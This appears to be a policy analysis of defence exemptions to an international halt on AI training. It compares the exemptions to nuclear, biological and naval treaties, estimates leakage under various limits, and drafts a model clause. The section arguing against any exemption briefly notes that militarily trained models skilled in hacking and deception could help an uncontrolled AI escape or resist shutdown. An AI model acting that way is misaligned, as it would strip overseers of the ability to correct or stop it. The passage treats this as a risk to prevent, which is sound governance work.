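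Australia told the IAEA in September 2021 that it planned to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, under a partnership called AUKUS. No country had ever concluded a paragraph 14 arrangement. Almost five years later, talks on Australia's arrangement were still continuing, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). They included the layout of the "material balance area", the zone at whose boundary the agency accounts for material going in and out. The agency had meanwhile visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. The mission has told the Board that, under the AUKUS agreement, the United States and Britain can send Australia nuclear material only once the arrangement is in place.

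Brazil is building its own submarine, which will use low-enriched uranium. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspectorate, ABACC. Article 13 of that agreement covers nuclear propulsion of submarines and other vehicles (IAEA, 2024). Brazil has been working out "special procedures" under the article since 2022, according to the Delegation of Brazil's *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), which reported progress in May but no finished arrangement. The Japanese Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025) said that the talks had accelerated and that the IAEA regularly verified design information.

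South Korea has joined them. By September 2026 it had told the agency that it intended to begin consultations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The Board discussed the three countries under separate agenda items on 18 November, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026).

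### The proliferation objection and the reply

In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, calls paragraph 14 a loophole. Rauf expects the three programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards, some of it weapons-grade. The agency assumes that 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for one bomb, so a tonne of it would be enough for 40. While the fuel is in military use, the agency loses its unbroken record of where the material has been.

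Rauf also points to South Korea's undeclared experiments between 1982 and 2000, in which scientists enriched uranium and separated plutonium, as the IAEA reported in 2004. Rauf adds that more than four years after Australia's announcement, other countries still know very little about the planned reactors and fuel. In an article for InDepthNews, Rauf argued that whatever Australia and Brazil agree will set a precedent for every country that follows.

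The AUKUS partners answer that the treaty's drafters foresaw nuclear submarines and wrote paragraph 14 to cover them. They also argue that the IAEA has clear authority to negotiate such arrangements in confidence and that interference by other governments would politicise its work, as the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna put it in March 2026. Australia's reactors will arrive as welded units fuelled for the submarine's whole life, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Brazil replies that a conventionally armed submarine running on low-enriched uranium poses no proliferation risk. It has also asked the agency to release its progress reports on the programme.

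According to the analyst Noah Mayhew, the critics mainly want a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement. AUKUS supporters resist this because it would let rivals such as China delay Australia's arrangement. The legal reply is sound, but it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy, because other countries can't judge the safeguards until they see the terms.

The objection is stronger for AI, and the reply is weaker. Fuel is hard to remove from a welded reactor, and if someone did remove some, the agency could find the shortage when the rest returned to safeguards. Chips come back from exempt training unchanged, and the model they produced can be copied without leaving any shortage.

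An AI version of paragraph 14 would therefore need a ceiling on quantity and checks at the hall's boundary throughout the exempt period. Drafters should also agree on the model text before any military applies for an exemption, while no government has a particular project to defend.

### Declarations without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but permits research on defences against them. It has no inspectorate. Since 1987 its parties have exchanged yearly declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added biodefence programmes and past weapons work. In most years since, fewer than half the parties have filed one.

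Filing a declaration did not prove that a state was honest. The Soviet Union submitted declarations while tens of thousands of people worked in its secret biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992.

The United States left work that it considered legal out of its yearly declarations. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret, undeclared projects, all of which American officials called defensive. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether others could do the same unnoticed, and had used it to make harmless bacteria. A Pentagon intelligence agency also planned to create a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines, because Russian scientists had reported making one.

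Other governments could not have told from the outside whether the projects were defensive. Daley notes that the same equipment can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. This helps explain why negotiators never agreed on an inspectorate. Disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls also hindered agreement.

A report on exempt AI work would have the same weakness if a military had to list its "significant" or "defensive" projects, because the military would decide which ones qualified. Requiring it to list every chip and every operation would leave less room for judgement.

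Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, must report their exports and imports of conventional weapons every year, and each may choose to let only the other parties read its report. Nearly all the reports for 2015, the first year, were public. A substantial minority are now private, and the share of parties that report at all has fallen.

An arms sale involves two parties, so a reader can compare the seller's report with the buyer's. If the reports are confidential, governments can still make this comparison, but journalists and researchers cannot. An AI body could similarly check a military's chip register against the manufacturer's sales records, but a training run has no second party whose records it could check. Drafters should specify which facts are confidential, because if each state can choose, secrecy may gradually become normal.

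### Site data under START I

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged much more sensitive information under the START I treaty, which was in force from 1994 to 2009. Each side told the other how many long-range missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where they were, updated the figures every six months, and sent notices of changes in between. The public could see many of the totals, but the exact coordinates and site diagrams stayed secret.

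Inspectors then visited the declared sites to check the figures. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of inspections in the treaty's first few years. The two sides also shared nearly all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any playback equipment and format details needed to read it. This largely removed the kind of obstacle that had made the SS-25 dispute hard to settle. The equivalent for AI would be to supply a chip's activity logs together with the software needed to read them.

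Under START I, each side could check much of the other's data by satellite, because missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive. The germ-weapons declarations lacked this advantage. Daley places AI clusters between missiles and biotechnology in how easily they can be checked. They use a lot of power and need specialised chips, but the same cluster may serve a company, a university and an intelligence agency.

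Some parts of an AI report therefore deserve more trust than others. Outsiders can check sites and chip counts, which makes them more like the START I data. The category of work is harder to check, much like a biodefence declaration, so the other parties shouldn't rely on it without inspection.

Telling a rival where the missiles were also revealed little, because its satellites had usually found them already. Satellites would probably also find a hall with 10,000 chips, but not one with 800. The international body could keep the coordinates of smaller halls confidential and reveal them only after a challenge, to avoid giving a rival targets it couldn't have found itself.

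### Reports as warning

Even if the parties can't agree on a low ceiling, they can learn from reports what a rival is doing. Daley proposes a reporting system for the United States and China that wouldn't require either to stop training. Both would declare training runs above a set size in advance, and a jointly run secretariat would compare the declarations with chip inventories and other evidence. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but one that could still make surprises less harmful.

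The same reasoning applies to a defence exemption, under which militaries keep training models legally. A government that learns of a large foreign training run before it starts can ask questions, improve its own defences or threaten to leave the agreement. If the government learns of the run only after someone has copied the finished model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

The register in the MIRI draft would be updated every 90 days, which is too infrequent for a large cluster. The table shows how much training each cluster could do between updates at 40 per cent of peak speed, and the longest reporting interval that would keep unreported training below 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of a yearly ceiling of 10^25 FLOP.

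| Chips in use | Training possible in 90 days (FLOP) | Longest reporting interval |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 90 days |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 17 hours |

A quarterly report is about right for 800 chips. With 10,000, the military would have to report weekly, and with 100,000 only automatic reporting would be fast enough. Advance notice of each large run partly makes up for slow reporting, but only if the military is honest about its plans.

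More frequent reports also reveal more about a laboratory. According to Daley, a series of apparently harmless figures could show how often it runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, and a rival could store the figures and analyse them later with better AI. The inspected side would therefore release less data. The other side would then be less certain and demand more access, which would increase the worry about spying. Better monitoring technology could thus make an agreement harder to reach.

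Daley's main remedy is to design each report to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and to let that state check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. Before the system went into use, specialists would try to extract secrets from realistic reports. Recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley acknowledges that it is still unknown whether the methods would work against a determined government.

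A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to warn its rivals. Daley thinks reciprocal warning is plausible only if both sides expect a small lead to be temporary. The defence ministry with the best models would probably be the least willing to report.

### Which body could receive the reports

No existing organisation has a mandate to receive confidential reports on military AI training from both the United States and China.

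| Body | Status | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Exists, with both countries as members | Its statute covers only atomic energy |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Exists, with both countries as members | Its treaty covers only chemicals |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Exists | Its mandate excludes military AI |
| Coalition Technical Body | Proposed by Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese vetoes |
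| Joint US–Chinese secretariat | Proposed by Daley | Other countries with chips would also have to cooperate |

The IAEA has the most relevant experience, including decades of protecting commercial and industrial secrets. But its Board might treat military AI much as it has treated the submarine dispute. Rauf blames political quarrels for the Board's failure to oversee the safeguards system properly. A new body could adopt the IAEA's confidentiality rules without being governed by its Board.

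The UN might eventually create a body that could receive confidential reports. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. An overseer could receive military reports only if governments agreed to include military AI in the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

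The United States and China could start reporting to each other sooner through a direct channel. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices joined by a dedicated link that later carried the notices required by START I. Similar offices could exchange chip registers and advance notices of large training runs. They couldn't verify the reports, so each government would have to rely on its own intelligence until a joint inspectorate existed.

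Governments could test the reports before any halt begins. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency measures and adding the limits in stages. For nuclear testing, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 test ban treaty later adopted. AI is moving too fast for such a long trial, but a few months of trial reports from a civilian cluster would give negotiators some evidence of what each line of a report reveals and which lines an inspector can check.

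## Combining the limits and comparing their leakage

Each limit blocks only some routes of leakage, so drafters will probably need several. The example of the military with 10,000 H100-equivalents helps show what each limit achieves alone and what it adds to the others.

### A measure that can rank the designs

The earlier estimate of 41 to 44 per cent is for how fast a military's own models improve. It is the same for a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP a year as for one ten times higher, so we can't use it to rank the designs. A more useful measure is how far an exemption takes the military beyond the best model that existed when the halt began.

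Suppose the military trains with C FLOP a year, spread evenly, and methods improve by a factor of g each year. After T years its new training is worth

W = C × (g^T − 1) ÷ ln g

in today's FLOP. Suppose also that the military adds all of this to a copy of GPT-6 Astra, which took about 10^27 FLOP. Without a halt, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 × g a year, taking the middle of the four- to fivefold range for growth in training compute. If a halt without an exemption stopped all progress beyond Astra, then

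leakage = log(1 + W ÷ 10^27) ÷ (T × log(4.5 × g)).

If all 10,000 chips train for three years and methods improve threefold a year, W is about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The military's best model would then have four times Astra's effective compute. Without a halt, the frontier would have grown about 2,500-fold, so the leakage is 18 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

The percentages in the table are calculated and cover permitted work, and the tenfold column shows the effect of better methods. The last three columns cover the other routes. Entries in words are judgements.

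| Design | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 5 years, tenfold progress | Relabelled civilian work | Undeclared work | Results passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket exemption | 8% | 18% | 26% | 45% | High | Low | High |
| Reports only | 8% | 18% | 26% | 45% | Medium | Low | High |
| Fine-tuning only, 10^23 FLOP per run | 8% | 18% | 26% | 45% | High | Medium | High |
| End date after three years | 8% | 18% | 11% | 21% | High | Medium | High |
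| Ceiling of 10^25 FLOP a year | 0.7% | 3% | 9% | 32% | Low | High | Medium |
| The same ceiling, cut by two-thirds each year | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 11% | Low | High | Medium |
| Fine-tuning only, 10^24 FLOP per model in total | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 12% | Medium | High | Medium |
| Ceiling of 10^25 FLOP a year, ending after three years | 0.7% | 3% | 2% | 9% | Low | High | Medium |
| All the limits in the model clause below | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.7% | Low | Medium | Medium |

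Most of the assumptions favour the military, namely that it already holds the strongest model, that training this model further works as well as starting afresh, and that its researchers improve methods as fast as the whole field did. If a small, closed laboratory improved methods by only 10 per cent a year, a blanket exemption would leak about 5 per cent over five years instead of 26 per cent.

The fine-tuning row with a per-run limit also assumes that inspectors approve every run. The lower efficiency of reinforcement learning would reduce that row's five-year figure to between 11 and 21 per cent.

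The number of chips affects leakage more than any of these assumptions. If a government moved 90,000 civilian chips into a blanket exemption, first-year leakage would rise from 8 to 46 per cent. This is the reason for a closed list of sites with a cap on the chips at each.

### Which limits need each other

Reports alone don't change what training is permitted. A ceiling without reports has low calculated leakage, but the calculation assumes that the military obeys a limit nobody is checking. A ceiling and reports together give inspectors a number to compare with the chips and power use they can measure.

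A ceiling and an end date also reinforce each other. Over five years at the threefold rate, leakage is 9 per cent with the ceiling alone, 11 per cent with the end date alone and 2 per cent with both. The ceiling keeps leakage small in the early years, and the end date prevents it in the later years, when better methods make each operation worth far more.

Lowering the ceiling every year achieves much of the same reduction in leakage, as long as the cuts match the pace of research. If methods improve tenfold a year, cutting the ceiling by two-thirds annually still allows 11 per cent leakage over five years. Adding a three-year end date reduces that to between 2 and 3 per cent, so an end date partly protects against a wrong forecast of how fast research will progress.

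In the table, a ban on pre-training with only a per-run limit on fine-tuning leaks as much as a blanket exemption, so it also needs a cumulative limit. Even with one, a military could save the whole 10^24 FLOP for the final three days of a five-year exemption. At the tenfold rate, that would double leakage from 12 to 24 per cent, unless the agreement also limits how much of the total the military may use in any twelve months.

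Once the permitted work is this small, hidden work becomes the largest risk. Under the model clause, a secret cluster of 1,000 chips running for five years would raise leakage from under 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent, and a cluster of 100 would raise it to 2 per cent. Only the part of this increase that military secrecy makes possible counts against the exemption, but inspectors would still reduce leakage more by finding one such cluster than by halving the legal ceiling again.

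None of the limits reliably stops ideas from spreading. If military researchers improved training efficiency threefold a year and everything they learned reached civilian laboratories, then in a little over six years a lawful civilian training run of 10^24 FLOP would match Astra. At the tenfold rate, it would take three years.

### A model clause

The following clause combines the limits for a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Italics mark the choices negotiators could make differently.

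1. A state may carry out exempt training only at sites listed in an annex, which gives each site's boundary and the serial numbers of its chips. It may list only chips that its armed forces held *one year before negotiations began*, up to *800 H100-equivalents*. Every other AI chip stays under the ordinary limits, whoever owns, rents or uses it.
2. At a listed site, a state may further train models that it registered before the agreement took effect. *It may not train a new model from scratch.*
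3. All training at a state's listed sites, including the generation of training data, may use no more than *10^25 FLOP* in any twelve months. This ceiling falls by *two-thirds* each year.
4. Further training of a registered model may use no more than *10^24 FLOP* in total, and no more than *a third* of that in any twelve months. The total includes all copies, merged versions and descendants, and any training by allies.
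5. The exemption ends after *one year*. *A majority of the other parties* may renew it for a year at a time, but it ends permanently after *three years*. On the end date all exempt training stops and the chips must already be at a monitored civilian site.
6. Every *90 days*, the state reports its chips, its running total of operations, the models it has trained and the results of agreed safety tests to an international body. Inspectors may count the chips and check the operations at any time. The body keeps the details secret and tells *every party* whether the state is within the limits, over them, or impossible to confirm.
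7. A state may not give weights, data or methods from exempt training to *civilian developers or other states*.
8. If a report is more than *14 days* late, a state exceeds a limit, or a state refuses an inspection, its exempt training stops *immediately*. It resumes only if a majority of the other parties agree.

The renewal vote in paragraph 5 needs the expert review and the other safeguards discussed under end dates. The three-year maximum also ends the exemption before the ceiling falls below the ordinary limit on one civilian run.

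The ordinary rules would also need a cumulative limit on fine-tuning, or a military could do more of it under those rules than under the exemption. The exemption's advantages for a military are larger runs and more secrecy about the code and data.

The next table gives an alternative for the main choices and its likely effect.

| Choice in the clause | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
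| Up to 800 chips | 10,000 chips, mostly sealed | A military that broke the seals could train 10^25 FLOP in 29 days instead of a year |
| No new models | New models within the yearly ceiling | Three-year leakage rises from 0.1% to 0.7% |
| 10^24 FLOP per model | 10^25 FLOP per model | Three-year leakage rises from 0.1% to about 0.5% |
| Three years at most | Five years at most | Five-year leakage at tenfold progress rises from 0.7% to about 10% |
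| Results to every party | Results only to the United States and China | Other states must trust the two countries with the most to hide |
| No transfer of methods | Publication of safety methods | Civilian researchers benefit, but the same methods may make models more capable |
| Training stops immediately after a breach | Training stops after a vote | The military can continue while the others debate |

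### Responding to a breach

A military with 10,000 chips performs about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP a week. If the parties took 30 days to decide on a response, as the Iran deal allowed the UN Security Council to do, the military could use another full year's allowance in that time. With 800 chips, it would use less than a tenth of that amount. An automatic stop is therefore more useful than a severe penalty that takes months to agree on.

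The stop doesn't have to imply guilt. In a false alarm, a military would lose a few days of training while inspectors followed the clarification and investigation steps that Baker and colleagues suggest. A small overrun should only reduce the state's next allowance, but a hidden cluster should end its exemption, because inspectors could no longer trust its other declarations.

If a state refuses to stop, the others need leverage from outside the exemption. Scher and colleagues list export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans, and would let the coalition disrupt a project to build superintelligence if necessary. Export controls work slowly against a state that already has the chips. They also work badly against the United States or China, because together they control much of the supply and, in the draft, the council that would impose the penalty.

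Sabotage is the last resort. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states are already close to "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a balance in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Their examples range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. To keep this balance stable, they recommend agreeing on steps of escalation, being more transparent about data centres, and building them far from cities.

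A defence exemption's closed list and reports would help rivals distinguish a permitted project from a dangerous one, which should make a mistaken attack less likely. Rivals would also learn where to strike. But the target would be a military base, possibly one belonging to a nuclear power, so a threat to bomb it over an overrun of 10^24 FLOP would not be credible.

No response can recover a model that the state has already copied, though the other parties could demand that the state submit it for safety testing.

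### The case against any exemption

If the main danger is that people lose control of a superintelligent AI, it doesn't matter who trained it. Scher and colleagues argue that avoiding extinction requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a simple halt as a strategy, but they agree that a state that lost control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority would endanger every other state.

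Let U be the smallest amount of training that would give a military something useful beyond existing models, and D the smallest amount that could produce a model nobody can control. An exemption makes sense only if U is smaller than D and the ceiling lies between them. Nobody knows D. It falls as methods improve, and a military's assurance that it is more careful than a company does not change it. A ceiling high enough to be useful may therefore also allow a model nobody can control.

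Military secrecy makes the problem worse because fewer outsiders can examine the model. Its developers are also likely to train it in hacking and deception, which would help an uncontrolled AI escape or resist shutdown.

The leakage table is weak evidence against this argument because it measures general progress by effective compute, and a small amount of specialised training can greatly change a particular ability. The model clause allows 10^24 FLOP per model. That is at least ten times what DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning that multiplied R1-Zero's competition score by five. An exemption that leaks 0.1 per cent by the formula could still produce a model that is much better at hacking.

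Refusing all exemptions would also restrict armed forces less than it seems. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a military could keep using existing models and fine-tune them on billions of words of secret documents without seeking permission.

The argument is strongest against pre-training and against heavy reinforcement learning in hacking or AI research. It is much weaker against work such as adapting an existing model to read radar images, where U is probably small and a loss of control is hard to picture.

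### What if states refuse?

The usual reply is that governments won't sign a halt that covers their armed forces, and that a halt with some leakage is better than none. At the UN in September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A government that believes this has little reason to stop its military from training frontier AI.

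A simple calculation shows how much an exemption has to help. Let p be the chance of a halt without an exemption, q the chance with one, and L the leakage. If harm rises in proportion to progress, the exemption prevents more harm overall when

q × (1 − L) > p.

If p is 30 per cent, q would have to exceed 40 per cent at a blanket exemption's five-year leakage of 26 per cent. At 45 per cent leakage, the tenfold figure, q would have to exceed 55 per cent. The model clause leaks so little that almost any gain in the chance of agreement would justify it.

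The inequality fails if harm comes mainly from crossing the threshold D. A single military that crossed it could then undo everything the halt achieved, and a more popular agreement would be no safer. The disagreement over exemptions is therefore largely about whether AI risk grows gradually or appears suddenly at some level of capability.

Trump's remarks also don't show that an exemption would change his mind. He objected to international control and to giving up a lead, and a military exemption leaves both objections in place. An exemption is more likely to persuade a government that already wants a halt but can't get its defence ministry to agree.

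### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most prominent American proposal for a halt, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has no advertised exemption. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers of advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

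*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the ban to every "person or entity" and mentions no exception for defence. Companies that broke the rules would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

Those words may not cover the armed forces. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* in 2019. "Entity" is broader, and a definition in the bill could override the presumption. A legislator who wants to cover the Pentagon should name it, because otherwise government lawyers could read the bill as exempting it entirely, even if the sponsors intended no exemption.

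The bill clearly covers the companies that supply the Pentagon. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The article, which opposes the bill, notes that the bill's sponsors say today's models can already do both.

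A ban on possession would be much harder on a military than a compute limit would be. An exemption for deployment and fine-tuning assumes that the military may keep the models it has, while a ban on possession could take them away from its contractors. Hacking is also an ability that a cyber command would pay for. If Congress took up the bill, defence officials would probably ask first for an exception to the list of traits and care less about the 10^25 compute limit.

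Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill had long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress where it began. In November Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" in the next Congress against AI that builds better AI, and suggested that it might attract Republican support. Exempting the Pentagon would matter even more in such a bill, because the military would then be the only American institution allowed to pursue the most dangerous form of AI research.

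### When rivals stay outside

A domestic ban also raises the question of what foreign rivals would do. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be needed but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. In response to such concerns, the sponsors would make an international ban a goal of American foreign policy and support it with export controls.

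The case for a wide exemption is strongest when developers outside the halt keep training. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate its rivals completely. A government that expects this won't limit its military to 800 chips while an outsider runs 100,000.

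But a wide exemption granted in advance would let every member train freely even if no outsider did. It would also give outsiders a reason to keep building, because they would see the members' militaries building too. A conditional exemption, which widens only in response to an outsider's training, avoids much of both problems.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had such a rule in Article 21, the "escalator clause". Only the United States, the British Empire and Japan had accepted the treaty's limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and Britain was worried about French and Italian shipbuilding. If one of the three thought that construction by an outside power had materially affected its security, it could tell the other two how much more tonnage it needed and why, and then build it without their consent. The other two could make proportionate increases in the same class of ship.

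Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap. A second London treaty, signed that year without Japan, had a similar rule for battleships. After Japan refused in 1938 to say whether it was building ships above the 35,000-ton limit, Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They were right to treat the refusal as a warning, but Japan was building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, so the new limit was far too low to match it.

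If an AI halt copied Article 21, each military could decide for itself that it felt threatened and raise its ceiling. Others would then raise theirs. Suppose five militaries are each allowed 10^25 FLOP a year, and one raises its ceiling to 10^26 to match an outsider. If the other four follow, a single foreign project will have increased the combined allowance tenfold. For the military with 10,000 chips, five-year leakage under a fixed ceiling would rise from 9 to 24 per cent.

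Drafters could keep the idea but tighten the terms. An expert panel, rather than the military that wants the increase, would estimate the outsider's training capacity. The increase would be no larger than the estimate justified, would last six months at a time, and would end if the outsider joined the halt or shut the project down. The parties would have to try export controls and sanctions before granting an increase.

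The trigger would have to be construction, because it would be too late to act once a model was finished. Large purchases of chips, power equipment and cooling systems usually come months before training starts. If an outsider refused to explain these purchases, the panel could treat it as Japan was treated in 1938 and assume that all the chips would be used for training.
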